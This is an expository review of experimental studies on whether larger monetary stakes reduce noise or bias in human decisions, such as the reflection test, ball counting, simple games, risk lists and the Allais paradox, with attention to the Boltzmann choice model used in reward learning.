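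### When the most common answer is wrong

Across all pay levels, 39% of answers to the reflection test were right and about half were the intuitive wrong one. No Boltzmann model with a positive β can produce this pattern. The model makes an option more likely the more it pays, and only the right answer pays anything, so the right answer should be the most common however small β is.

The model also gives equal probability to options with equal reward. All wrong answers pay nothing, so 10 shillings should be no more popular than 7 or 63. The attraction of 10 is a systematic bias, and adding lapses would not explain it, because random picks would be spread evenly over all the possible answers. Giving each person their own β would not explain it either, since the right answer would still be the most likely one for every individual and therefore for the group. A negative β would make the right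 answer the least common, but would still leave 10 and 63 equally common.

Separating the obvious wrong answer from all the others shows what the money changed.

| Bonus | Right answer | Obvious wrong answer | Any other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (not randomised) | 34% | 54% | 12% |
| 130 shillings | 38% | 48% | 14% |
| 13,000 shillings | 48% | 39% | 13% |

The share of stray answers, shown in the last column, stayed at about 13% when pay was higher. Most guesses and arithmetic errors would end up in that column, so the share should have fallen if higher pay had worked by reducing noise. Almost all of the improvement came from people who would otherwise have given the obvious but wrong answer and now found the right one.

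With the large bonus, the right answer also became more common than the obvious one. In a Boltzmann model, higher stakes can widen one option's lead over another but cannot reverse it. Someone who saw only the answers given for the large bonus might miss this problem, because the right answer would be ahead and they could attribute the errors to a low β.

The formula for the stakes exponent k also gives a misleading result for the reflection test. Fewer than half of the answers were right at either bonus, so k comes out at about −0.4, as if the larger bonus had made people less accurate. The formula works better for the drinking-age cards, which most participants solved. It gives a k of about 0.06, and only about 0.2 even if the gain is taken from the top of the confidence interval. Nearly four in ten participants still failed the problem for 13,000 shillings, whereas a fixed β, which requires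 a k of 1, predicts that almost everyone would solve it.

Participants favoured the same errors on the abstract problems, with even less sign of improvement when the bonus was larger. With the small bonus, 30% of participants made the mistake of turning over the 8 and the green card, while 19% chose the correct pair. Four cards allow 16 possible selections, including turning over none, so random guessing would produce any particular selection about 6% of the time. The mistake was no less common with the large bonus.

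In the percentage version of the base-rate problem, 38% of participants with the small bonus ignored the base rate completely and gave the test's detection rate, such as 80%, as their answer. With the large bonus, this share fell to 27%, but correct answers did not increase and the average answer came no closer to the truth. It seems that some people began to doubt this shortcut but had no better method. An experimenter who measured only use of the shortcut would have concluded that the larger bonus improved performance.

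Rational inattention can allow for people favouring a particular wrong answer, but if each unit of information takes a fixed amount of effort to acquire, it predicts that such errors nearly vanish when the payoff grows a hundredfold. Enke and colleagues argue that their results count against explanations of this kind. They single out a theory in which anchoring is a sensible way to save mental effort and should decrease when accuracy pays more.

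A defender could reply that people who are already certain of the wrong answer see no point in seeking information, whatever the stakes. The confidence ratings partly support this. The reply is consistent with the idea that people manage their attention sensibly, given what they believe, but not with the prediction that higher stakes remove their errors.

### Other evidence on pay and reasoning

The Nairobi results match earlier findings. Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth reviewed 74 experiments in 1999 and found that financial incentives most often left average performance unchanged, although they usually made it less variable. According to Enke and colleagues, Camerer and Hogarth concluded that no replicated study had eliminated violations of rationality purely by raising incentives. They compared thinking to industrial production, with effort as labour and know-how as capital. Higher pay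 can increase effort immediately, but participants who lack the know-how cannot acquire it during an hour in the laboratory.

If pay reduces noise but not bias, people's answers should vary less, but their average should be no closer to the right answer. For example, if ten people's guesses are scattered around 70 when the right answer is 8, greater care may bring their guesses closer to 70.

Evidence on the reflection test alone is more mixed. Branas Garza, Lenkei and Kujal (2019), in *Cognitive reflection test*, combined 118 studies with 44,558 participants and found no effect of paying for correct answers. Studies that pay may differ from those that don't in other ways, such as whom they recruit, and these differences can hide a small effect. Yechiam and Zeif (2023), in *Revisiting the effect of incentivization on cognitive reflection*, therefore pooled only experiments that compared paid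 and unpaid participants directly. Across 2,836 people, incentives improved scores by 0.21 standard deviations, which puts the average paid participant ahead of about 58% of unpaid ones. They also reanalyzed the earlier review's data, accounting for how much each study had paid. Among studies that used money as the incentive, both the presence of payment and its size then had a significant effect.

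These estimates mostly compare no payment with a modest one. In Nairobi, scores on the reflection test rose by about 0.20 standard deviations when the bonus grew from 130 to 13,000 shillings. Multiplying an existing bonus by 100 therefore raised scores about as much as introducing a bonus does in a typical experiment.

Incentives have a similarly small effect on the conjunction fallacy, the belief that two things together are more likely than one of them alone. In the best-known example, people read about Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, and judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Across experiments with 3,276 participants, an average of 45% answered such questions correctly without incentives and 55% with them. Larger payments did not improve accuracy more than small ones. Incentives therefore reduce biased reasoning somewhat, but many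 errors remain.

### Choking under pressure

*Large Stakes and Big Mistakes* (Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues, 2009) describes experiments in India and the United States in which very large rewards often made performance worse. In the Indian experiment, 87 residents of a rural town played six games, one participant at a time. Ariely and colleagues randomly assigned each person a maximum payment of 4, 40 or 400 rupees per game. Average monthly spending in rural India was 495 rupees per person, so someone in the 400-rupee group who excelled at every game could have earned almost half a year's spending.

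Players earned the full amount for a "very good" result and half for a "good" one. In one game they had to fit nine metal quarter-circles into a frame, within two minutes for the full payment or four minutes for half. Three others involved repeating a sequence of coloured lights, recalling the last three digits of a list that stopped without warning, and steering a steel ball past the holes in a tilting maze. In the remaining two, players threw balls at a target and rolled a ball along a pair of rods.

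| Maximum per game | Games with a "very good" result | Share of possible earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 4 rupees | 25.6% | 35.4% |
| 40 rupees | 22.2% | 36.7% |
| 400 rupees | 6.3% | 19.5% |

Raising the stakes from 4 to 40 rupees made no significant difference, but raising them from 40 to 400 cut the share of very good results by more than two-thirds. A researcher who had tested only the two smaller amounts would have concluded that stakes hardly matter.

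The study is small, with about 29 people at each level of pay. Results were in the same direction in most of the six games, but the drop in earnings was statistically clear in only three when each game was analyzed separately. The games also involve little choosing between options. A player whose steel ball falls through a hole knew where it was supposed to go. Pressure made players carry out the task less well, which does not show that people under pressure would pick a worse loan or prefer a worse answer.

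The effect did not appear in every task. In a further experiment, Ariely and colleagues had American students add numbers, which required some thought, and press keys as fast as possible, which required almost none. Very high pay improved the key-pressing but not the adding. When a task depends on effort alone, extra motivation can still improve performance at levels where it interferes with thinking.

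The Nairobi students showed no comparable collapse, although their bonus also grew a hundredfold. Part of the difference may be that they had less at stake in total. Their single bonus was worth about 1.3 months of typical spending, while the best-paid Indian players could win almost five months' worth over the six games. Time pressure may explain another part. The students had up to 100 minutes for a session of about an hour, and nobody used it all. Many of the Indian games required quick reactions or steady hands, and an experimenter worked with each player individually. A player who loses a minute to nerves in a two-minute game can't make it up, as someone solving an untimed puzzle can.

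Uri Gneezy took part in both projects. In *Experimental methods* (2026), a review of his field's methods, he criticises experimental economists for insisting on payment with almost religious zeal. He accepts that incentives sometimes increase effort and reduce noise, but says the effect depends on context. Small payments can displace people's own wish to do well, and very large ones can make them perform worse under pressure. Complicated payment rules may also confuse participants more than they motivate them. If he is right, no single k will describe even laboratory tasks, and β need not rise or fall steadily as pay increases.

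### Learning and advice

Critics of such experiments can object that real decisions rarely resemble a one-off puzzle. A couple choosing a mortgage can compare offers for weeks, ask relatives who have bought a home, or pay an adviser. The Nairobi students saw each problem once and had to solve it alone. If they could have phoned someone who knew probability theory, 13,000 shillings would have given them a strong reason to do so, and the bonus might have had a much larger effect.

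The objection is correct that the experiment measures only how much people gain from their own effort over a few minutes, so it cannot supply a value of k for decisions where they can buy expert advice. But people seek advice only when they suspect they need it, and participants who rated their confidence at 6.2 out of 7 would have had little reason to seek it.

Learning requires repetition and feedback, and the largest decisions offer the least of both, as Thaler's comparison of milk with houses shows. Enke and colleagues also note that researchers have found biases in real markets and other high-stakes settings, although those studies seldom compare large incentives with ordinary ones.

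Teaching seems to work where pay has limited effect. An online experiment with 3,667 people compared ways of encouraging careful thought, and a training session on common biases raised reflection scores more than any other method, including payment. This supports the idea that the students lacked know-how more than motivation. It also suggests how stakes could matter outside the laboratory, by leading people to learn more before they choose.

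The lack of feedback may even make the puzzles more relevant to reward learning. Someone who judges which of two chatbot answers gives better medical advice may never find out whether they were right, and may be just as confident as the students were about the cards.

The choice of problems is a more important limit on the Nairobi results. The researchers deliberately chose tasks already known to mislead people, so the error rates and the weak effect of pay are poor evidence about ordinary decisions in which most people know what to do. A shopkeeper who can add but sometimes misreads a digit will catch most of those slips by going through the bill again. Higher stakes should reduce errors of that kind much more readily than they correct a mistaken belief about which card to turn over.

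## Experiments on games and attention tasks

Taking care reliably makes people more accurate at counting. Someone who counts the coloured balls on a screen one by one nearly always gets the number right, while someone who only glances at them is often wrong. Researchers have used such screens to measure how much more careful people become when they are paid more for accuracy. Others have varied the pay in simple games, where players must also work out what someone else will do.

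### Counting balls for pay

In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2018) showed 52 students screens of 100 red and blue balls. The students knew that either 49 or 51 balls were red, with equal probability, and had to say which. They could take as long as they liked. A correct answer earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points, and each point added one percentage point to the chance of winning $40, so 95 points should be worth 19 times as much as 5 points, even to someone who values each extra dollar less than the last.

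Each student answered 50 questions at each reward level. The table compares their accuracy with what the Boltzmann model predicts if β keeps the value that fits the 5-point questions.

| Reward | Correct answers | β per point | Errors predicted by a fixed β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 67% | 0.142 | 33% |
| 40 points | 71% | 0.022 | 0.3% |
| 70 points | about 72% | 0.014 | 0.005% |
| 95 points | 75% | 0.012 | 0.0001% |

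Accuracy rose by only 8 percentage points when the reward increased 19-fold. That gives a stakes exponent k of about 0.15, whereas a fixed β requires k = 1. Measured per point of reward, β fell by 92%.

Pooling different people can make k look too low. Suppose half of a group has a β of 10, the other half has a β of 0.01, and the gap is 1. The first half almost never errs and the second half practically guesses, so the group errs 24.9% of the time. At ten times the stakes, the group errs 23.8% of the time, which implies a k of about 0.02, even though every individual has a k of 1.

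Dean and Neligh therefore also compared each student's accuracy at different rewards. In 66 of 221 comparisons, accuracy rose significantly less than a fixed β predicts, and in only 8 did it rise significantly more. Pooling cannot explain these individual results. Still, 21 students did not depart significantly from a fixed β. The journal version, *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (Dean and Neligh, 2023), again concludes that people adjust their attention to incentives, but not in the way that information costs proportional to Shannon's measure imply.

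Another of their experiments shows that incentives change how closely people look. Students could take 50 points for certain or choose a risky option that paid slightly more than 50 if there were 51 red balls and slightly less if there were 49. They had so little to gain from checking the balls that it made sense to take the certain 50. The experimenters then added a third option, which paid 100 points if there were 49 red balls and nothing if there were 51. This made it worth finding out how many balls were red, and students who found 51 had a reason to choose the original risky option. When there were 51 red balls, the share of choices going to that option rose from 28% to 56%. A Boltzmann model with a fixed β cannot produce this increase, because adding an option lowers the share of every existing one.

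Difficulty also affected accuracy when the reward stayed the same. In another experiment, students earned $10 for correctly saying whether at most 50 balls were red. Accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points for each additional ball between the number of red balls and 50. Screens that are easier to read therefore raise β.

### People who did not respond

Averages hide large differences between people. Some students in the ball experiment were right about half the time whatever the reward, as if guessing, while others were nearly perfect even for 5 points. In *Estimating Information Cost Functions in Models of Rational Inattention*, Dewan and Neligh (2019) studied such differences by varying the reward in much finer steps. Their 81 participants saw between 38 and 42 dots and had to give the exact number, again without a time limit. Each participant did this 100 times, once for each whole-number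 reward from 1 to 100 points. A point was worth a 1% chance of a $10 or $20 prize.

The answers of 70 of the 81 people were consistent with rational inattention, which here requires that accuracy never falls as the reward rises and that people make sensible use of what they see. Forty-two of these 70 became significantly more accurate at higher rewards, and the other 28 did not.

Those 28 may still have cared about the reward. A participant who always counts carefully has no room to improve, and 100 answers are too few to detect a modest change. Someone who is right about half the time would need to improve by roughly 28 percentage points between the smallest and largest rewards to pass the test that uses all 100 answers. Dewan and Neligh also tested the lower and upper halves of the reward range separately, which helps detect people who respond only within a narrow range.

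They then fitted nine curves to each of the 42 responsive participants. The logistic curve, which is the Boltzmann formula with a fixed β, fitted 19 of them best. This is the best evidence for the standard model in any of these experiments, although those 19 are less than a quarter of the whole sample.

Another 10 were best described by a single jump in accuracy. Suppose a person gets the right number 30% of the time by glancing and 80% of the time by counting carefully, and finds the effort of counting as bad as losing 30 points. Counting raises the chance of being right by 50 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only when the reward exceeds 60 points. The person's accuracy is therefore 30% for any reward below 60 points and 80% for any reward above it. An experimenter who tested only rewards below 60 would find a k of 0 and miss the jump. More gradual curves of other shapes fitted the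 remaining 13.

### Changing one player's stakes

To measure k in a game, the experimenter must hold the opponent's behaviour fixed, and the participant must know this. Otherwise, a participant whose prize rises may change their choice only because they expect the opponent to react.

Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves avoided this problem by letting a participant's earnings depend on someone whose own earnings did not depend on that participant. They divided people into four groups according to the size of their own prize and their opponent's. In one group, everyone had a small prize and was matched to others in the same group. Participants with a large prize and small-prize opponents were also matched to people from that group. Both groups therefore faced the same opponents, who had no reason to adjust to anyone's larger prize, and the participants knew this. Any difference between these two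 groups must come from the participants' own stakes.

The experiment had 1,714 participants, about half recruited online in 2020 and the rest in 2026. The researchers randomly assigned each person a large or small prize, an opponent with a large or small prize, and one of two games. After two unpaid practice rounds, each participant made a single choice and estimated how likely the opponent was to choose each action. Either the choice or the estimate determined their pay.

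Each point in the game was again a 1% chance of winning a prize, which was $22 in the high-stakes groups and $2.50 in the low-stakes groups. Anyone who missed the prize received $2. A point therefore increased expected pay by 20 cents in the high-stakes groups and half a cent in the low-stakes groups, a 40-fold difference.

The next table shows a participant's points in the harder game. Each row is one of the participant's actions, and each column is one of the opponent's.

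| Own action | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B | Opponent plays C | Opponent plays D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 70 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 30 | 40 | 70 | 10 |
| C | 20 | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| D | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |

D earns less than C whatever the opponent does. Game theorists call such an action dominated, and choosing it is a clear error for anyone who wants the money. If nobody plays D, B always earns more than C, and if nobody plays C either, A always earns more than B. Reaching A therefore takes three steps of reasoning. In the simpler game, playing A against C or B against D earns 80 instead of 10. B then earns more than either C or D whatever the opponent does, so reaching A takes only two steps.

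Larger prizes for the participants themselves had the following effects.

| Outcome | Simpler game | Harder game |
|---|---|---|
| Dominated choices | −13.0 points | −5.4 points |
| Choices of A | +19.7 points | −1.1 points |
| Best responses to stated beliefs | +20.8 points | +15.8 points |
| Best responses to opponents' actual choices | +19.7 points | +12.8 points |
| Response time | over 40% longer | over 40% longer |

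A best response is the action that earns the most on average, given how likely the opponent is to choose each action. All of these effects are statistically clear except the one on choices of A in the harder game. Participants also did better against their opponents' actual choices. Even if they reported beliefs that justified whatever they had chosen, that cannot explain this improvement.

Participants with larger prizes also thought their opponents were less likely to make dominated choices, by 7.7 percentage points in the simpler game and 2.5 in the harder one. Their estimates were also more accurate in several respects. This suggests that, besides making fewer slips, they put more effort into working out the game.

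They underestimated, however, how much stakes would affect other people. In the simpler game, small-prize opponents chose A 32% of the time and large-prize opponents 57% of the time. Large-prize participants put these chances at 30% and 34%. The published frequencies show that high-stakes players concentrated more on a single action in both games. Participants expected this change but thought it would be much smaller. The frequencies contradict a King's College London news article, *Do higher stakes make for better decisions?* (2026), which attributes the difficulty of predicting high-stakes opponents to their more varied behaviour.

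### Why the hardest action did not become more popular

Only about 15% of participants chose A in the harder game, whatever the prize. Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves interpret this to mean that complexity limits how much effort helps. Participants who thought for longer moved towards B but rarely took the third step to A.

Their figures suggest another reason, which is that A did not earn the most points. Against the choices that small-prize opponents actually made, B earned an average of 48 points, C earned 37 and A earned 34. Against large-prize opponents, B earned 46 and A earned 44. A is best only if the opponent is unlikely to play C, and many opponents played C. A participant who worked out all three steps but doubted that others would do the same should have chosen B. Participants chose B more often as their own prize grew.

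An observer who counted every choice other than A as an error would conclude that stakes made no difference in this game. An observer who counted departures from the best response to opponents' actual choices would find an improvement of nearly 13 points. The same problem arises whenever the right choice depends on what other people will do. For example, someone who sells a house for less than the theoretical best price may have judged the buyers correctly.

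### Does one β fit both prizes?

Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves fitted the logit formula separately to the low-stakes and high-stakes groups and found that choices were more sensitive to points when the prize was larger. Each point was worth 40 times as much in the high-stakes group, so if β per dollar were fixed, sensitivity to a point would be 40 times as high in that group.

The published choice frequencies imply a far smaller increase. The calculation below compares participants who all faced small-prize opponents, with each action valued at what it earned against those opponents.

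| | Simpler game | Harder game |
|---|---|---|
| β per point, small prize | 0.032 | 0.042 |
| β per point, large prize | 0.066 | 0.069 |
| Ratio | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Implied k | 0.19 | 0.13 |

A single β clearly does not fit both prizes. If the small-prize β per dollar also applied to the large prize, about one large-prize participant in 100,000 would have chosen B over A in the simpler game. In fact, 35% chose B. These values of k are rough and apply to the group as a whole. Each person made only one choice, so the data cannot show how much of the shortfall comes from pooling people with different values of β.

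The formula also fails when it uses opponents' actual choices. In the simpler game with small prizes, 40% of participants chose B and 32% chose A, although A earned 9 points more on average. As in the reflection test, no positive β can make the worse option more popular.

Participants' beliefs largely explain this. They thought opponents would play D about 18% of the time, but the true figure was 11%. B earns 80 points against D and A earns 10, so overestimating D made B look better than it was. Under the group's average beliefs, A's advantage shrinks from 9 points to 2. A logit model based on stated beliefs fits the data better, with a mean squared error more than 40% lower. Even so, the share of participants choosing the best response to their own beliefs rose only from 40–50% to 60–70%, when a 40-fold increase in stakes at a fixed β should have brought it close to 100%.

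*The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games* (McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber, 2000) tested the logit prediction in an earlier experiment by multiplying the payoffs of simple two-player games. Each player has two actions and does best to be somewhat unpredictable. The paper found little support for the shift in play that a fixed β predicts. A version of the model that allowed players to differ fitted significantly better, which suggests that pooling matters in games too. But a better fit from a more flexible model doesn't establish that each player's β stays fixed as the payoffs grow.

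### Putting a price on a known sum

Drichoutis, Palma and Feldman (2024), in *Incentives and Payment Mechanisms in Preference Elicitation*, gave people an even simpler problem. Across three experiments with over 3,800 participants, they varied how they paid people. In the first experiment, participants stated the lowest price at which they would sell a card that the experimenters would buy back for a known sum, such as $2. A computer then drew a random offer. If the offer was at least as high as the stated price, the participant sold the card for that offer. Otherwise, the participant kept the card and received the known sum for it.

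The best price to state is $2. Someone who asks for $3 will turn down an offer of $2.50 and end up with 50 cents less. Many people still state a different price, and earlier research suggests that they misunderstand the rules.

Prices were closer to the true value when the card was worth more, and further from it when the offers came from a wider range. Multiplying all payoffs by ten would both raise the card's value and widen the range of offers. Since these two changes had opposite effects on accuracy, the study does not show whether multiplying all payoffs would reduce errors, although the first result alone seems to suggest it would.

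A wider range of offers also makes the same mistake cost less. If every offer between $0 and $4 is equally likely, asking for $3 instead of $2 costs an average of 12.5 cents. If offers go up to $8, it costs 6.25 cents. People who weigh effort against earnings might therefore take less care when the range is wide.

Participants also did no better when payment was certain than when it was only possible or hypothetical, which counts against this explanation. If the loss from a mistake had been guiding their effort, removing that loss should have made them less accurate. Drichoutis and colleagues found much the same pattern in an auction with the same best strategy, although people made fewer errors there. They conclude that the way a problem is presented matters more than the details of payment. The task takes little effort once someone understands it, and people who don't understand the rules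 can't learn them from being paid.

### What extra time buys

The link between extra time and better choices varies greatly between tasks. In the games, participants who took twice as long were more likely to choose the best response to their opponents' actual choices, by about 11 percentage points in the simpler game and 8 in the harder one. For the typical participant, who took about a minute, doubling the time meant spending one more minute. In the Nairobi experiment by Enke and colleagues, an extra minute was associated with an improvement of only about one point. Neither comparison proves that the time caused the improvement, since people chose how long to spend.

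A player can also benefit from incomplete reasoning, because just noticing that D is always worse than C prevents one error. In a counting task, everyone knows the method, and someone who has only glanced at the screen knows they haven't counted. The card-selection task in Nairobi offered neither of these advantages.

Even with a known method, k was only about 0.15 in the ball experiment, partly because the sums were so small. Only one of each student's 200 questions counted for payment, so a correct answer to a 95-point question was worth an average of 19 cents, and many students evidently decided that careful counting was not worth the trouble. If k stayed at 0.15 as the payment for a single screen rose to $1,000, the error rate would fall from 25% to about 2%, which seems plausible because most people would count the balls at least twice for that much money. By contrast, a fixed β estimated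 from the 5-point questions implies an error rate well below 2% when a correct answer is worth just 8 cents.

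## Experiments on risky choices, where taste and error mix

Researchers can't mark a choice between gambles right or wrong, as they can a count of coloured balls. Someone who takes $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing gives up $10 on average, but they may dislike risk, or they may have misread the offer. Most data used in reward learning, such as people's preferences between chatbot answers, have the same problem.

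When people choose differently between gambles at higher stakes, their tastes may have changed, or the noise in their choices, or both. Suppose someone picks a safe option 70% of the time when little money is involved and 90% of the time when a lot is. They may like safety as much as before and be choosing more carefully, or they may have become more averse to risk and be choosing no more carefully than before.

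When people make fewer errors, the option most of a group chooses can change even if nobody's taste does. Suppose 60% of people slightly prefer the safe option and choose it 55% of the time at low stakes, while the other 40% strongly prefer the gamble and always take it. The safe option then gets 33% of all choices. If errors disappear at high stakes, its share rises to 60%.

### Ten choices in a list

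Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, gave people a list of ten choices between a safe option A and a risky option B. Option A paid $2.00 or $1.60, and option B paid $3.85 or $0.10. In each row, the chance of the higher payoff was the same for both options, and it rose from one row to the next, as these five rows show.

| Row | Chance of the higher payoff | Average payoff of A | Average payoff of B |
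|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $1.64 | $0.48 |
| 4 | 40% | $1.76 | $1.60 |
| 5 | 50% | $1.80 | $1.98 |
| 7 | 70% | $1.88 | $2.73 |
| 10 | 100% | $2.00 | $3.85 |

Someone who cares only about the average payoff picks A in the first four rows and B in the other six. More cautious people switch to B later. In the last row both payoffs are certain and B pays more, so picking A is an error for anyone who wants more money, whatever they think of risk.

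After completing the list for these small sums, 150 people faced it again with every payoff multiplied by 20. Another 19 people faced payoffs multiplied by 50, and 18 faced payoffs multiplied by 90. At 90 times the original payoffs, A was worth $180 or $144 and B was worth $346.50 or $9. The experimenters paid participants for their choice in one randomly drawn row of each list. To play for the larger sums, participants had to give up what they had won on the first list, so that earlier winnings would not affect their choices.

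People became more cautious as the sums grew. On average, they picked A in about 5.2 rows of the first list, 6.0 rows when the payoffs were multiplied by 20, 6.8 when multiplied by 50 and 7.2 when multiplied by 90. At the highest stakes, six of the 18 participants picked A in every row in which B might have left them with $9. When Holt and Laury asked people to imagine the larger payoffs without paying them, the average stayed around five.

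Most of this change looks like a change in taste rather than a drop in noise. If everyone wanted seven safe choices at every scale but filled in some rows at random, an average of 5.2 would require random answers in 90% of the rows, because random answers produce five safe choices on average. Nearly everyone who chose that erratically would return to A at some point after picking B. Someone who filled in the whole list at random would avoid returning to A only about 1% of the time. But only 28 of 212 people returned to A on the first list.

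The same evidence is of little use for judging how noise changes with stakes. About 5.5% of participants (only two of 37 people) returned to A when the payoffs were 50 or 90 times larger, compared with 6.6% on a final list with small payoffs.

### The noise rule Holt and Laury fitted

Holt and Laury did not use the Boltzmann formula. In their model, the probability of choosing A is

P(A) = U_A^(1/μ) / (U_A^(1/μ) + U_B^(1/μ))

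where U_A and U_B are the expected utilities of the two options, meaning the average values a person places on their possible payoffs. A higher μ means more noise. With μ = 1 this is the Luce ratio rule, in which only the ratio between the two values matters.

How people value money determines whether scaling the payoffs affects the rule. In the most common model, a person values a sum m at m^(1−r)/(1−r), where r is their coefficient of relative risk aversion. Someone with an r of 0 cares only about average payoffs, someone with an r of 0.5 values money in proportion to its square root, and a higher r means more caution. Multiplying all payoffs by s multiplies every value by s^(1−r). This factor cancels out of the ratio, so the person chooses as before and the stakes exponent k is 0.

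People did choose differently, contrary to that prediction. Holt and Laury therefore let risk aversion rise with the payoffs. Their fitted curve implies an r of about 0.3 for $2 and about 1.2 for $180. They kept a single μ for all four stake levels, so in their model the entire change comes from taste. The model's good fit to average choices does not show that noise stayed the same, because they did not fit a version in which μ could vary.

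The last row of the list shows that this model can match how cautious people are on average and still be badly wrong about their errors. The fitted values imply that 3% of people would take a certain $2.00 over a certain $3.85, and that almost 20% would take a certain $180 over a certain $346.50. Nobody playing for real money made this mistake at any scale. The model predicts it because the curve flattens so much at large sums that $346.50 seems worth only about 21% more than $180, and the noise often reverses a difference that small.

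### Did the order of the lists matter?

Everyone who played for large sums had already completed the list for small ones, and most had also completed it for imaginary large ones. Harrison, Johnson and colleagues (2005) objected, in a comment also titled *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, that this experience could have changed people's choices, whatever the payoffs. In a reply with the same title, Holt and Laury accepted the objection and reported new experiments, run in 2004 with 216 students. In some of these, each person saw only one list. The next table gives the average number of safe choices in all three studies.

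| Experiment | Small payoffs | Large payoffs | Payoffs multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holt and Laury, original | 5.2 | 6.0 | 20 |
| Harrison and colleagues, small list first | 5.3 | 6.4 | 10 |
| Harrison and colleagues, large list only | – | 6.0 | 10 |
| Holt and Laury's reply, small list first | 6.1 | 7.1 | 20 |
| Holt and Laury's reply, one list per person | 5.7 | 6.7 | 20 |
| Holt and Laury's reply, one list per person, unpaid | 5.6 | 5.7 | 20 |

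Harrison and colleagues found that people who had already completed the small list made 0.4 more safe choices than people who went straight to the large one. Order may therefore explain part of the original effect, but it does not explain all of it, because people who saw only one list still made one more safe choice when the payoffs were 20 times larger.

The reply also suggests that chance may explain much of such a difference. The two groups that began with the small paid list had faced the same choices up to that point, yet their averages also differed by 0.4. The evidence that real payoffs make people more cautious is therefore much stronger than the evidence for an order effect.

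### Small payments and no payments

At small stakes, it seems to matter little whether people actually receive their winnings. Hackethal, Kirchler and colleagues (2020), in *On the (Ir)Relevance of Monetary Incentives in Risk Preference Elicitation Experiments*, tested this with 838 private investors, 251 professional investors and 638 students. They randomly assigned people to receive either a flat fee or the same fee plus their winnings from one task.

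Each participant completed four standard tests of risk taking. One was Holt and Laury's list, with a top payoff of about €46 for investors and a quarter of that for students. In another, investors received €24 and decided how much to put into a project that was equally likely to pay back 2.5 times that amount or lose it all.

Across four tests and three groups of people, 10 of the 12 comparisons showed no systematic difference between the two kinds of payment. Both exceptions were on Holt and Laury's list, where students and professional investors were slightly more cautious when they could win the money. Participants who could win the money took no longer on the tasks and gave no fewer inconsistent answers, so incentives had no visible effect on noise either.

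This large study makes a substantial effect unlikely, especially among private investors. It could have missed a modest effect among professionals, because the sample was only large enough to reliably detect differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. The €46 prize was also probably too small to affect a fund manager's choices. The results agree with Holt and Laury's reply, in which people behaved almost identically with real and hypothetical payoffs when the payoffs were small, and differed only when they were large.

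### The Allais paradox for several months' income

Some patterns of choice conflict with the standard theory of rational choice whatever a person's attitude to risk. The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known example in 1953. In the first problem, a person chooses between a certain prize X and a gamble with an 89% chance of X, a 10% chance of 5X and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, they choose between an 11% chance of X and a 10% chance of 5X.

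The second problem is the first with an 89% chance of X removed from both options. Under expected utility theory, in which people weight the value of each outcome by its probability, removing the same chance from both options cannot change which one is better, so someone who takes the certain X in the first problem should take the 11% chance of X in the second. But many people take the certain X in the first problem and the gamble on 5X in the second.

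Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues (2024), in *How Real is Hypothetical?*, tested whether higher stakes reduce these violations. They ran the experiment online with 955 students from the Nairobi laboratory that Enke and colleagues used for their reasoning problems. X was either 100 Kenyan shillings (less than a dollar) or 10,000 shillings. At the higher stakes, the top prize of 50,000 shillings was worth about four months' income. Participants who could win money made only one choice, so that a second choice could not affect the first. The table shows how many took the safer option.

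| Payoffs | First problem | Second problem | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, real | 14.8% | 5.1% | 9.8 points |
| Large, real | 56.0% | 31.8% | 24.1 points |
| Small, imaginary | 27.5% | 10.6% | 16.9 points |
| Large, imaginary | 47.8% | 17.0% | 30.8 points |

Under expected utility theory without noise, the difference should be zero. With real money, the difference more than doubled when the stakes rose a hundredfold. Participants did take a little more time, as the median rose from 118 to 137 seconds.

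Some people's tastes must have changed, because fewer errors alone cannot explain why so many more people took the safe option. Someone who prefers that option and sometimes errs at random should still choose it at least half the time. With small payoffs, 14.8% chose it in the first problem, so at most 29.6% can have preferred it. If tastes had stayed the same, fewer errors could not have raised the share to 56%.

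Gneezy and colleagues also argue that noise hides some of the violations instead of creating them, because random errors push choices in both problems towards an even split, which reduces the difference between them. That argument depends on the type of noise. Under expected utility theory, the two options differ in value by the same amount in both problems, so noise of a fixed size would affect both equally. Under the ratio rule that Holt and Laury used, the same difference affects choices less in the first problem, where both options are worth more.

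Suppose people follow expected utility theory with the ratio rule and μ = 0.2. If they value 5X at five times X, they take the safer option 16% of the time in the first problem and almost never in the second. If greater caution at high stakes makes 5X worth only twice as much as X, these shares rise to 39% and 5%. The gap between the two problems more than doubles, as it did in Nairobi, even though everyone's underlying preferences satisfy the theory. This simple model does not fit the actual shares, since it predicts 5% in the second problem instead of 32%. But it shows that ordinary risk aversion combined with noise could explain part of the growth in apparent violations.

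The results for unpaid choices in Nairobi conflict with those in Holt and Laury's experiments. In Nairobi, making imaginary payoffs a hundred times larger made people clearly more cautious, and their answers about large imaginary sums were closer to real high-stakes behaviour than their choices for small real sums were. They still underestimated how cautious they would be when the large sums were real. The results may differ because a guaranteed prize worth most of a month's income is easier to imagine than the payoffs in a list of ten gambles.

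### When a cautious person looks like a careless one

The standard model adds noise of a fixed size to the value of each option. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, proved that with the usual ways of valuing money, this model implies that once people are cautious enough, those who are even more cautious choose the riskier option more often. Their example is a choice between a certain $5 and a gamble that pays $60 with probability 10% and $1 otherwise. The table applies the Boltzmann formula with β = 1.

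| Risk aversion r | Value of the gamble minus value of $5 | Chance of choosing the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.90 | 87% |
| 0.5 | −1.12 | 25% |
| 0.75 | −1.27 | 22% |
| 1 | −1.20 | 23% |
| 2 | −0.70 | 33% |
| 5 | −0.22 | 44% |

More cautious people choose the gamble less often up to an r of about 0.75, but more often beyond that, although they should want it less. At a high r, $5 and $60 seem worth almost the same, so noise of a fixed size largely decides the choice.

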